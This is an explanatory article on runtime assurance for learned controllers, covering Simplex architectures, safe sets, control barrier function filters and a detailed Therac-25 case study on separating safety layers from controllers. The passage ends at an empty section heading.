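# Runtime assurance: pairing learned controllers with designed safety layers

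## What runtime assurance is and why learned controllers call for it

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a machine safe while it operates. A controller that engineers have not fully verified runs the machine, and a simpler, verified component checks each command and steps in when one would lead to danger. Engineers developed the method for industrial plants and aircraft. Much of the current interest comes from engineers who want trained neural networks to control vehicles, aircraft or other machines that can do serious harm.

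A controller is whatever chooses a machine's next action. It may be a program, a circuit or a person, and it works in a feedback loop. Sensors measure the machine's state, the controller turns the measurement into a command, and motors, valves or rudders carry out the command. This changes the state, and the loop repeats, about ten times a second or faster in a digital flight control system. The state is the set of current quantities needed to predict what the machine will do next under a given command. For a car driving straight at a wall, distance and speed are enough. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, whereas an ordinary controller follows rules that its designers wrote.

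### Why evidence from before operation runs short

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four terms that people often confuse when arguing about whether to trust a controller. Verification is finding out whether a system meets its requirements, and validation is finding out whether it meets its users' needs. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will function as intended. Certification establishes that the system conforms to the standards for its class. Traditionally, nearly all the evidence is gathered before the system enters service, which is called design-time assurance.

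Civil aviation shows how much evidence that can mean. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says a catastrophic failure, one that normally destroys the aircraft or kills several people, has to be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure goes back to Concorde in the 1960s, when British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted systems to cause fewer than one in ten million flight hours. Analysing every hazard together proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit.

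The result is less extravagant than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of suffering such a failure in just one of the many critical systems on board.

Nobody can test a program to that level. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly figure. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. A tester would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Relaxing the requirement to the FAA's figure divides these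 times by ten, which still leaves about 11 years with 10,000 copies, and a single observed failure is weak statistical evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a flawless test justifies. An observer who starts with no opinion, and who has watched a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure, should put the probability of another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When *t* equals *t*₀ that is one half, so a billion hours without failure give only even odds of a billion more. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on those beliefs. Somebody who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand has, in effect, to believe in the million beforehand.

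All of this holds for any complex program, including the software in airliners flying today, but conventional software is approved on a different kind of evidence. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which sorts it into levels from A, where failure would be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety (*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). Its central discipline is tracing, which *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes as connecting every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, so that nothing is missing or included without a reason.

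A trained network's behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted during training, and an engineer cannot point to the weights that implement a given requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that even the requirements are partly implicit, because the training data carry much of the intended behaviour. They also explain why structural coverage, the measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised, is less useful for networks. In ordinary code, an unexercised branch reveals a missing test or unnecessary code. But every neuron in a network helps process every input, so one test case can yield 100 per cent coverage and give the tester almost no information.

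So the learned controller lacks the substitute that made up for the limits of testing. This is a stronger reason for concern than the fact that networks make mistakes. Hobbs and colleagues do cite researchers who have built and verified provably safe network controllers, but they also find that the complexity of learned systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European regulator will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts stay out of the two most demanding levels.

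### The loop with a safety layer in it

Runtime assurance leaves the learned controller unverified and places a safety layer between it and the machine. At each step of the control loop, the learned controller receives the state and proposes a command. A monitor then checks whether the command is safe in that state. If it is, the command passes through unchanged; otherwise, the machine receives a different one.

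The system can produce that different command in two ways. A Simplex architecture discards the learned controller's command and switches to a fallback controller, a simpler one that engineers have verified. A safety filter instead changes the unsafe command as little as possible. In both cases, the safety layer consists of the assured parts around the learned controller, including any checks on incoming data. A part is assured when there is enough evidence for it to satisfy a safety assessment.

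Hobbs and colleagues write the arrangement as a function that takes the state *x* and the desired command *u*_des and returns the actual command *u*_act. Its first objective is to keep the system within its safety constraints. Its second is to keep *u*_act as close as possible to *u*_des, but safety takes priority whenever the two conflict. The safety layer can be much simpler than the learned controller because the learned controller handles speed, comfort, fuel and all the machine's other goals.

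The function does not depend on the internals of the controller that makes the proposals, which need not even be a computer. The system that pulls a diving F-16 away from the ground acts on a human pilot's commands. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of a patient after surgery who presses a button on a pump for more morphine. No one can verify the patient, but the pump as a whole must be certifiably safe.

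### A sorting program that cannot give a wrong answer

Lui Sha, the computer scientist most closely associated with the Simplex architecture, explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has two sorting programs. One is bubble sort, which goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is slow, but short enough to verify formally. The other is fast but complicated, and the programmer has failed to verify it. The user needs a correctly ordered list and would like it quickly.

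Sha runs the two programs in separate virtual machines so that a fault in the fast one cannot damage the slow one. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified object that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. When the program finishes, the same object checks in one pass that the items are in order. A timer based on the fast program's expected speed covers the case in which it never finishes. If the result is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

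Without the restriction on what the fast program may do, it could pass the check for order by returning the numbers one to ten every time. Without the timer, an endless loop would leave the user with no answer. Together, the precautions make the system correct for any program in the fast slot, and Sha notes that a human could do the sorting. They also limit the worst-case running time to the wait plus a bubble sort.

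Checking an answer can take far less work than producing it. Checking that a list of a million items is sorted takes just under a million comparisons, while sorting it with bubble sort may take about 500 billion. If a test is quick and complete, it is safe to accept any answer that passes, even from a source we have no reason to trust.

### Why a command is harder to check than a list

Control rarely offers such a test. We can't check whether "three degrees of left rudder" is the correct command just by looking at it, as we can with the list. Whether it is correct may depend on what the controller plans to do over the next minute, and two good controllers may well issue different commands at the same moment.

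Sha's answer is to check whether the verified controller could still recover from the state a command leads to. If it could, the command is safe to carry out, even if its quality is unknown. The monitor always rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other. It therefore lets through many poor commands, which reduce performance but still allow recovery.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference between being unharmed and being recoverable with a car two feet from a wall and travelling toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no command can now prevent the crash. The monitor must act earlier, while the brakes can still stop the car, so it has to judge each state by whether the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from there. The states that pass this test form what is formally defined as the safe set.

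The sorting system can always recover because, whatever the fast program does, the list remains a rearrangement of the original, and bubble sort can put any rearrangement in order. A fallback controller, by contrast, has to take over the aircraft at whatever height, speed and angle the learned controller has left it, and recovery from there isn't guaranteed. The check also relies on predictions from a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model.

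Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example already in service. Its flight control software includes two controllers. The normal one, written for the aircraft, is sophisticated and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The second uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which have been used for more than 25 years. Sha says that the aircraft, when flying under its normal controller, should stay inside the region where the older laws could keep it stable. Neither controller is learned, but runtime assurance needs the same relation between its controllers.

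### From plant upgrades to neural networks

The Simplex architecture began as an answer to a maintenance problem. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory that had a proven way to improve its product but never used it. The software change was small, but the technician who wrote the programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process. They argue that factories and defence systems were keeping outdated software because a failed upgrade was too great a risk.

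The standard protection of the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. This guards against a broken computer but not against a design error, which every copy shares. Voting also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote any improvement, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

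They stopped requiring the computers to give identical answers. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both meet the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. The other computers monitor whether the one in control keeps the plant within agreed limits, and remove it from control if it does not. To demonstrate the architecture, they had a computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving. They invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bug they liked at the application level. They reported that the demonstration showed control could get better but not worse.

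Sha published the general principle in 2001 as "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Crenshaw also observed that developers had found the architecture difficult to use because it was unclear which problems it solved.

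A trained network is an obvious candidate for runtime assurance because, like the upgraded factory program, it has attractive features but no adequate proof of safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex to handle conditions that designers did not anticipate and that design-time evidence therefore does not cover. The learned controller keeps its authority only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. *GURU* (2026) applies the same pattern to a hierarchy of learned software agents, with a rules engine as the monitor and validated algorithms as the fallback. In aviation, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, assesses runtime assurance as one way to reduce risk but still calls for new AI-specific standards.

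Runtime assurance appeals to people who train networks because networks change often. Hobbs and colleagues claim that an assured safety layer keeps the whole system safe whichever controller proposes the actions, so engineers can retrain or replace the learned part without repeating the verification. If they are right, the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use) still holds after every update. But they also caution that runtime assurance should supplement rather than replace other grounds for confidence in the main controller, and that it is unsuitable for some systems.

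The claim also depends on three conditions that Sha lists. Faults in the unverified part must be unable to corrupt the safety layer, and the verified controller must run on time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The 1995 architecture tried to meet the first two conditions on a shared computer by giving the application its own region of memory and the safety unit priority on the processor. Sha later proposed putting the verified controller on a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system could not affect it.

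## Therac-25 and the case for keeping safety layers separate

Sha's conditions require a barrier between an unverified program and the parts that check it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, largely lacked such a barrier, and between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence. Some details are still missing because, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents.

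### A beam that needed the right equipment in front of it

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to give two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumours, the machine aimed a beam of electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current used in electron treatment.

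The equipment for both treatments sat on a turntable. In a third position, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would land, and the beam was supposed to stay off. If the machine produced the current used for X-rays while the target and filter were out of the way, an extremely strong raw beam would hit the patient.

AECL's earlier Therac-20, developed with the French company CGR, also offered both treatments. It was an older machine with a computer added for convenience, and it kept its original safety hardware. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other unsafe operation. An interlock prevents an action, such as switching on the beam, until some condition holds.

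AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. Software took over many of the checks, including the one on the turntable's position. Some hardware protection remained, such as a system that cut the power after a hardware malfunction, but Leveson and Turner found no independent check that the software was working correctly. One programmer had written the software over several years, adapting code from an earlier model, the Therac-6. AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20.

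### Two software faults

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, prepared a patient for electron treatment. Most treatments used X-rays, so she typed "x" for the mode out of habit. She moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e", pressed return to accept the other fields and started the beam.

Several parts of the program ran at once and passed information through shared variables. Leveson and Turner explain the fault from AECL's own description:

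1. When the operator first reached the bottom of the screen, the keyboard routine had recorded X-ray mode and marked data entry as complete.
2. A second routine read the mode, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. During this wait the program should have looked for edits. It did so only while a certain flag was on, and the delay routine turned the flag off after the first magnet instead of the last.
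4. The operator corrected the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. The second routine missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. A third routine, which positioned the turntable, read the corrected mode and used the electron position.

The patient therefore received a beam at X-ray current with no target or filter in its path. The screen displayed the corrected mode, and apparently no part of the program compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

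The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain. It also showed a large underdose, because the intense beam had saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose and made them read low. The machine treated the event as a pause, so the operator could resume with one key. She did, as she often had before, and the beam hit the patient again. Later simulations put the possible dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the prescribed 180. He died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

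The centre had treated more than 500 people on the machine before the first of these accidents. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault and found that it appeared only when someone edited quickly. He had to practise to type fast enough, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the editing had to be fast. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find an error that depended on a skilled user's speed.

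The second fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, and then gave the command that should have returned it to the treatment position. During set-up, the program repeated a test routine several hundred times while it waited for other events. Each pass added one to a variable, and another routine checked the turntable if the variable was not zero. But the variable occupied a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

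The operator happened to give the command at that moment. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path, and the patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April from complications related to the overdose. The error that caused the overdose also left the console without a dose reading, because the mirror position had no ion chamber. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value on each pass.

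### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same problem. The machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then went months without doing so. Borger found that the students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and the cause was the same bug as in Tyler.

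On the Therac-20, the bug was only a nuisance because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so no patient was at risk. Comparisons this close are rare in accident research. The two machines differed in other ways, and the comparison covers the editing fault but not the counter fault. Still, the mechanism is clear enough that the other differences hardly matter.

The interlocks also hid software faults. The Chicago machine had been blowing fuses ever since the centre acquired it, but nobody had traced the cause because the faults hadn't hurt anyone. Meanwhile, AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the circuits that made their errors harmless. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that extensive use makes software safer. A safety layer can hide faults in the program behind it unless somebody investigates each time it activates.

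### What AECL calculated and what it told hospitals

AECL analysed the Therac-25's hazards in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysts left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. They did include computer failures, but apparently only those that began in the hardware. They assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" four in a billion, without justifying either number. After the accidents, a new analysis included software errors and assumed one failure per 10,000 hours for every kind of software event. Leveson and Turner doubt that a single figure could fit them all.

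AECL was just as confident in its replies to hospitals. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire the electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not.

After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty turntable switch. It could not reproduce the failure, but it redesigned the switch logic and announced that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff believed, partly because of this figure, that the machine could not be responsible. AECL also told them in a letter that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

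Tyler's physicist reported hearing much the same in March 1986. AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem instead, but an outside firm found none. The centre put the machine back into service four days before the second Tyler accident.

By then AECL had received several requests for a separate check. In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended using a potentiometer, a simple electrical position sensor, to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. The Canadian regulator requested an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer repeated the request in January, but AECL did not install one.

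### What the repairs added

After the Tyler overdoses, AECL first sent users a letter asking them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. In February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose, US and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The suspension lasted until August. An FDA report quotes an AECL manager as saying that the second Yakima overdose would have been prevented by changes that were planned after Tyler but still not installed nine months later.

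The final plan, from July 1987, fixed both known faults and made more than twenty other software changes, but it no longer relied on software alone. A new hardware circuit would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. A potentiometer would show operators where the turntable was, and another interlock would ensure that the target and filter were in place for X-rays. Faults in dose measurement would now suspend treatment, and the operator would have to re-enter everything.

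A consultant also inspected the code that controlled beam spreading and energy selection and found no faulty path. But the code was too complex for anyone to have much confidence in that result, so AECL added computer-independent interlocks for both functions. Ed Miller of the FDA could not say with certainty that all the software problems in the repaired machine were gone, but he was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic results. Runtime assurance relies on the same reasoning when it pairs a learned controller with a separate safety layer.

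### Six ways in which layers can be separate

A safety layer can be separate from a controller in one respect but not in another. The test of separation is whether a single failure could both make the machine dangerous and disable its protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

| What is separate | What this requires | The Therac-25 during the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The safety layer measures the danger with its own instruments. | The software used the same three switches to position the turntable and to check it. |
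| Computation | The safety layer has its own circuit or processor, which the controller's faults cannot alter or delay. | One program set up the beam and checked the set-up. |
| Power | Loss of the controller's supply leaves the safety layer working or the machine safe. | Power played no part in the two known faults. |
| Actuators | The safety layer can stop the machine without using the controller's outputs. | Software turned off the beam, apart from a power cut-off for hardware malfunctions. |
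| Designers | Different people design the two layers, preferably on different principles. | One programmer wrote both the control functions and the checks. |
| Authority | Neither the controller nor its user can override or reset the safety layer. | The operator could resume after a pause up to five times with one key. |

Separating a safety layer in one way doesn't make up for failing to separate it in another. The Hamilton repair made the switch readings more reliable, but the same program still ran the turntable check and could skip it. Miller later thought the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident as well. The single-pulse circuit had its own electronics and could block the beam without the software, but it still took its readings from the ion chambers. Users asked for an additional, fixed chamber, and the clinic in Halifax had already installed one on its own initiative.

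Authority to reset a safety layer is easy to overlook because it concerns people as much as circuits. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine produced an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions, so resuming treatment had become routine. AECL's first plan allowed only administrative staff to reset the new circuit.

All six kinds of separation make independence more plausible, but they don't guarantee it. How much they reduce the probability of joint failure is a separate question.

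### The rule for nuclear reactors

US regulations require a similar division in nuclear power plants. A reactor's control system keeps it running as intended, while its protection system acts automatically, for example by shutting the reactor down, when a limit is at risk of being exceeded. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, an appendix to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations, govern how the two systems may be connected.

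Criterion 24 requires separation between the control and protection systems. If any single component of the control system fails, or any component the two systems share fails or is out of service, what remains must still meet every requirement for the protection system's reliability, redundancy and independence. The systems may therefore share a component only if protection would survive its loss. The Therac-25 would have failed this test, since its control and its turntable check depended on the same software. The rule did not apply to medical machines or to Canadian companies, though AECL's main business by 1993 was designing and installing nuclear reactors.

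Under Criterion 22, conditions that could affect several protection channels together, such as an earthquake, maintenance work or the accident itself, must not cause a loss of protection unless the designer can justify the result on some other defined basis. Designers must also use techniques such as "diversity in component design and principles of operation" as far as practical. The criterion addresses failures like the one in Tyler, where the accident saturated and disabled the ion chambers meant to detect it. Criterion 23 requires a protection system that loses power to fail into a safe state or one that the designer has shown to be acceptable.

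A separate protection system can still contain a flaw that disables all its channels, especially if it is programmable. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports that nuclear plants often add a second system of a different design to guard against this. Countries differ on whether to allow that backup to be programmable too.

Regulators do not always require separation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts in its guidance that most non-power reactors can pose an acceptably small risk without it, although high-power test reactors may need it. In July 2026 the commission proposed letting applicants justify departures from the design criteria within a licence application, without a separate exemption. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC chairman wanted the final rule to reach the commission around the end of the year or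 early in 2027.

### More than a missing interlock

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on two bugs or on one absent interlock. If software error were the cause, the only remedies would be perfect software or no software in such machines, and they consider both conclusions too pessimistic. Fixing each flaw as it came to light did not make the Therac-25 safe, since "there will always be another bug". Their list of contributing factors includes the removal of the interlocks, poor software engineering, unrealistic risk figures and AECL's lack of any procedure for following up reports. Better hardware would probably have saved the patients in Tyler, but it would not have made AECL investigate the first lawsuit. Nobody has established which faults caused the first three accidents, so nobody can say for certain which measures would have prevented them.

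Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, although coding errors were to blame for the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler and Yakima. A safety layer such as an interlock can catch a program that breaks a correct rule, but if the rule is wrong, a layer built to the same rule will enforce the mistake. Leveson also found that engineers were still replacing hardware protection with software thirty years later, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained.

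The Therac-25 ran hand-written code with no learned component, and once Hager had reproduced the failure, engineers could trace it to a particular flag in a particular routine. A trained network may have no such line to correct, which makes an outside check more valuable. But the check was also unusually easy to design for the Therac-25. A few switches can establish whether the turntable matches the beam, and turning the beam off leaves the patient safe, whereas an aircraft in flight has no command that is safe in every state.

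## When to step in and how much to change

A moving machine is harder to check than the Therac-25's turntable, because a command that is harmless now may make harm unavoidable a second later. The monitor therefore needs a rule for judging whether a command could lead to unavoidable harm, and the safety layer needs a rule for replacing the commands that the monitor rejects.

### Safe now and safe later

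Hobbs and colleagues use two sets of states to describe the problem. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. The safe set contains the states from which an available control can keep the machine inside the constraint set forever. In their example, a car speeding toward a wall two feet away is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

A slower car makes the arithmetic easy. Let it be *d* metres from the wall and closing at *v* metres per second, and suppose its acceleration cannot exceed 1 m/s² in either direction. The only rule is not to go through the wall, so the constraint set is *d* ≥ 0. Braking as hard as possible from speed *v* takes *v* seconds and covers *v*²/2 metres. The car can stop in time if that distance is no more than *d*, or equivalently if

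*h* = 2*d* − *v*² ≥ 0.

The 2 in the formula is twice the maximum braking rate, so better brakes would raise it. At 8 metres the highest safe speed is 4 m/s, and at 2 metres it is 2 m/s. The formula applies while the car is moving toward the wall, since a car standing still or moving away is safe at any distance.

A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a machine that starts in the set never leaves it. Full braking makes the car's safe set forward invariant, because each metre of braking lowers both 2*d* and *v*² by 2, so *h* stays the same until the car stops. No controller can do this for the whole constraint set, since it includes states where the car is too close to stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues stress that invariance depends on both the machine and its controller. The viability kernel is the largest set that any available control can make invariant, and for the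 car it is the whole region where *h* is not negative. For more complicated machines, engineers usually settle for a smaller set that they can prove invariant under one fallback controller.

### The switch

In a Simplex architecture, the monitor predicts the state the requested command would produce by the next check and allows the command only if that state is in the safe set.

Suppose the monitor checks every half-second and the learned controller requests full throttle at 8 metres. If the car is travelling at 3 m/s, it would reach *d* = 6.375 m and *v* = 3.5 m/s by the next check. Stopping from there takes 6.125 m, so the monitor admits the request. If the car is travelling at 3.1 m/s, it would reach 6.325 m and 3.6 m/s, and stopping would take 6.48 m. The monitor rejects the request and the fallback brakes, although the present state is comfortably safe, with *h* = 6.39. A monitor that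 tested only the present state would have admitted the request, and half a second later no command could have prevented a crash.

If the system starts in the safe set, it stays there forever. When the monitor admits a command, the next state is in the safe set because the monitor has just checked it. When the monitor rejects a command, the next state is in the safe set because the fallback makes the set invariant. The same reasoning applies at every later step. This argument holds however the learned controller chooses its commands, as long as the prediction of the next state is right.

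Two of the switching formulas in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues have the test reversed. The first activates the fallback when *h* ≥ ε, where ε is a small margin. As printed, this would brake the car when it was far from danger and release it at the boundary. The condition should be *h* ≤ ε. The second formula, for simulated recoveries, activates the fallback when the predicted recovery succeeds with margin to spare, but it should do so when the recovery does not. The step-by-step algorithms later in the survey are correct.

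### Computing the safe set in advance or during operation

The formula for *h* explicitly describes the safe set. An engineer works it out before the machine runs, so the check is fast because the monitor only has to evaluate the formula. Few machines have a formula so simple. The general numerical method divides the state space into a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) used a grid of 81 × 81 × 81 points, about half a million, for a vehicle much like the car but free to move in two dimensions. The same resolution for the paper's 12-variable model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, would take about 8 × 10²² points. Engineers can often find a smaller invariant set by other means, but a monitor that relies on it will step in earlier than necessary.

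The alternative is an implicit safe set, which the monitor never computes in full. At each check, the monitor simulates the fallback controller from the predicted next state. The simulated path must stay inside the constraint set and end in a backup set, a small region that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely. This could be standing still short of the wall for the car, or flying in a circle clear of obstacles for a fixed-wing aircraft.

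At 8 metres and 3 m/s, the simulated recovery from the throttle request lasts 3.5 seconds and ends 25 cm from the wall, so the request passes as before. If the simulation covers only 3 seconds, it ends with the car still rolling at half a metre per second, and the monitor has to reject a safe request. A longer simulation avoids this, but it needs more computing time and gives errors in the model longer to build up. But an engineer can update a simulation when the surroundings change, whereas an explicit set may need recomputing from scratch. A simulation also checks the path only at separate moments, so the path could leave the constraint set and return between two checks. Hobbs and colleagues consider this acceptable for most practical purposes and suggest smaller time steps or an extra margin where it is not.

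Many designs do some of the computation in advance. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) computed recoverable regions for a wheeled robot under different conditions before it ran. During operation, the monitor assembled the region that fitted the robot's current situation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. Safety depends on the worst case, because a late decision is useless, and the worst case here was less than a tenth of the time available.

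### Handing control back

Once the fallback is in charge, the monitor needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. An unlatched switch returns it as soon as the learned controller's command passes the test. A latched switch returns it only after a separate release condition is met, such as a set time, a particular state or a person's approval.

The car example shows what can go wrong without a latch. Suppose the car starts 8 metres from the wall at 3 m/s, and the learned controller requests full throttle at every check. The monitor admits the first request and rejects the next seven, and the car brakes to a halt 25 cm from the wall. The monitor then admits the next request, because the car could speed up for half a second and still stop exactly at the wall. The car speeds up, brakes until it is just touching the wall, and then backs away, because the fallback accelerates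 away from the wall even from rest. Half a second later, the monitor admits the throttle request again. From then on, the car moves back and forth over the same 25 cm every two seconds, alternating between full throttle and full reverse.

Rapid switching between the learned controller and its backup, which engineers call chattering, makes a car uncomfortable to ride in even when no safety rule is broken. It also wears out actuators and disturbs other equipment. The ground-avoidance system on the F-16 avoids chattering by holding its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. In a system with a learned controller, a latch like this keeps that controller out of action for longer, so the machine loses more of the performance that justified using it.

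Another remedy is to blend the two commands, giving the fallback more weight as the machine nears the boundary. This smooths the handover, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the blend is hard to prove safe because conflicting commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command can send the machine straight into the tree.

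### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter looks for the acceptable command closest to the requested one. To find it for the car, start with how fast *h* changes. Distance shrinks at the rate *v*, and speed changes at the rate *u*, the commanded acceleration towards the wall. Therefore

d*h*/d*t* = −2*v* − 2*vu* = −2*v*(1 + *u*).

The car stays in the safe set if *h* never falls when it is zero. But a restriction that applies only at the boundary is of little use to a computer, which would have to catch the car at exactly that moment. The filter instead applies a milder condition everywhere in the safe set:

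d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a*·*h*.

Here *a* is a positive number that the designer chooses. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly. In continuous time, *h* can shrink no faster than an exponential decay at rate *a*, so it never becomes negative. Substituting the expression for d*h*/d*t* and solving for *u* gives a cap on acceleration:

*u* ≤ −1 + *a*·*h*/(2*v*).

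A function such as *h* is a control barrier function if, for every state in its safe set, at least one available command satisfies the condition. The car's *h* qualifies because full braking keeps *h* constant. The table compares the filter with the half-second switch when the learned controller requests full throttle at 8 metres.

| Closing speed (m/s) | *h* | Acceleration with the switch (m/s²) | Acceleration with the filter, *a* = 1 (m/s²) |
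|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 12.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 7.00 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3.1 | 6.39 | −1 | 0.03 |
| 3.9 | 0.79 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 4.0 | 0.00 | −1 | −1 |

Between 3.0 and 3.1 m/s, the switch goes from full throttle to full braking, while the filter barely changes its command. The filter begins to intervene earlier, at about 2.5 m/s, but more gently. The designer can adjust this trade-off by changing *a*. With *a* = 5, the filter allows full throttle at 3 m/s and commands only about half the available braking at 3.9 m/s.

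The general version applies to any machine whose state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* may now stand for several commands at once. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² over the available commands *u*,

subject to ∇*h*(*x*)·(*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

The first line measures how far the new command is from the requested one. In the second line, the gradient ∇*h* gives the direction in which *h* rises fastest, and its product with the machine's motion is d*h*/d*t*. The function α is zero at zero and increases with *h*. For the car, it is *a*·*h*. Because the constraint is linear in *u*, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve quickly. Hobbs and colleagues call the method active set invariance filtering. An implicit version applies similar constraints along a simulated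 recovery path.

They also say that such filters avoid chattering because their commands vary smoothly. Jäger and colleagues disagree, reporting that small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off. The two claims are probably about different things. The cap in the car example does change smoothly with distance and speed, but a real filter works in discrete steps from noisy measurements.

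### When the check comes too late or the brakes are too weak

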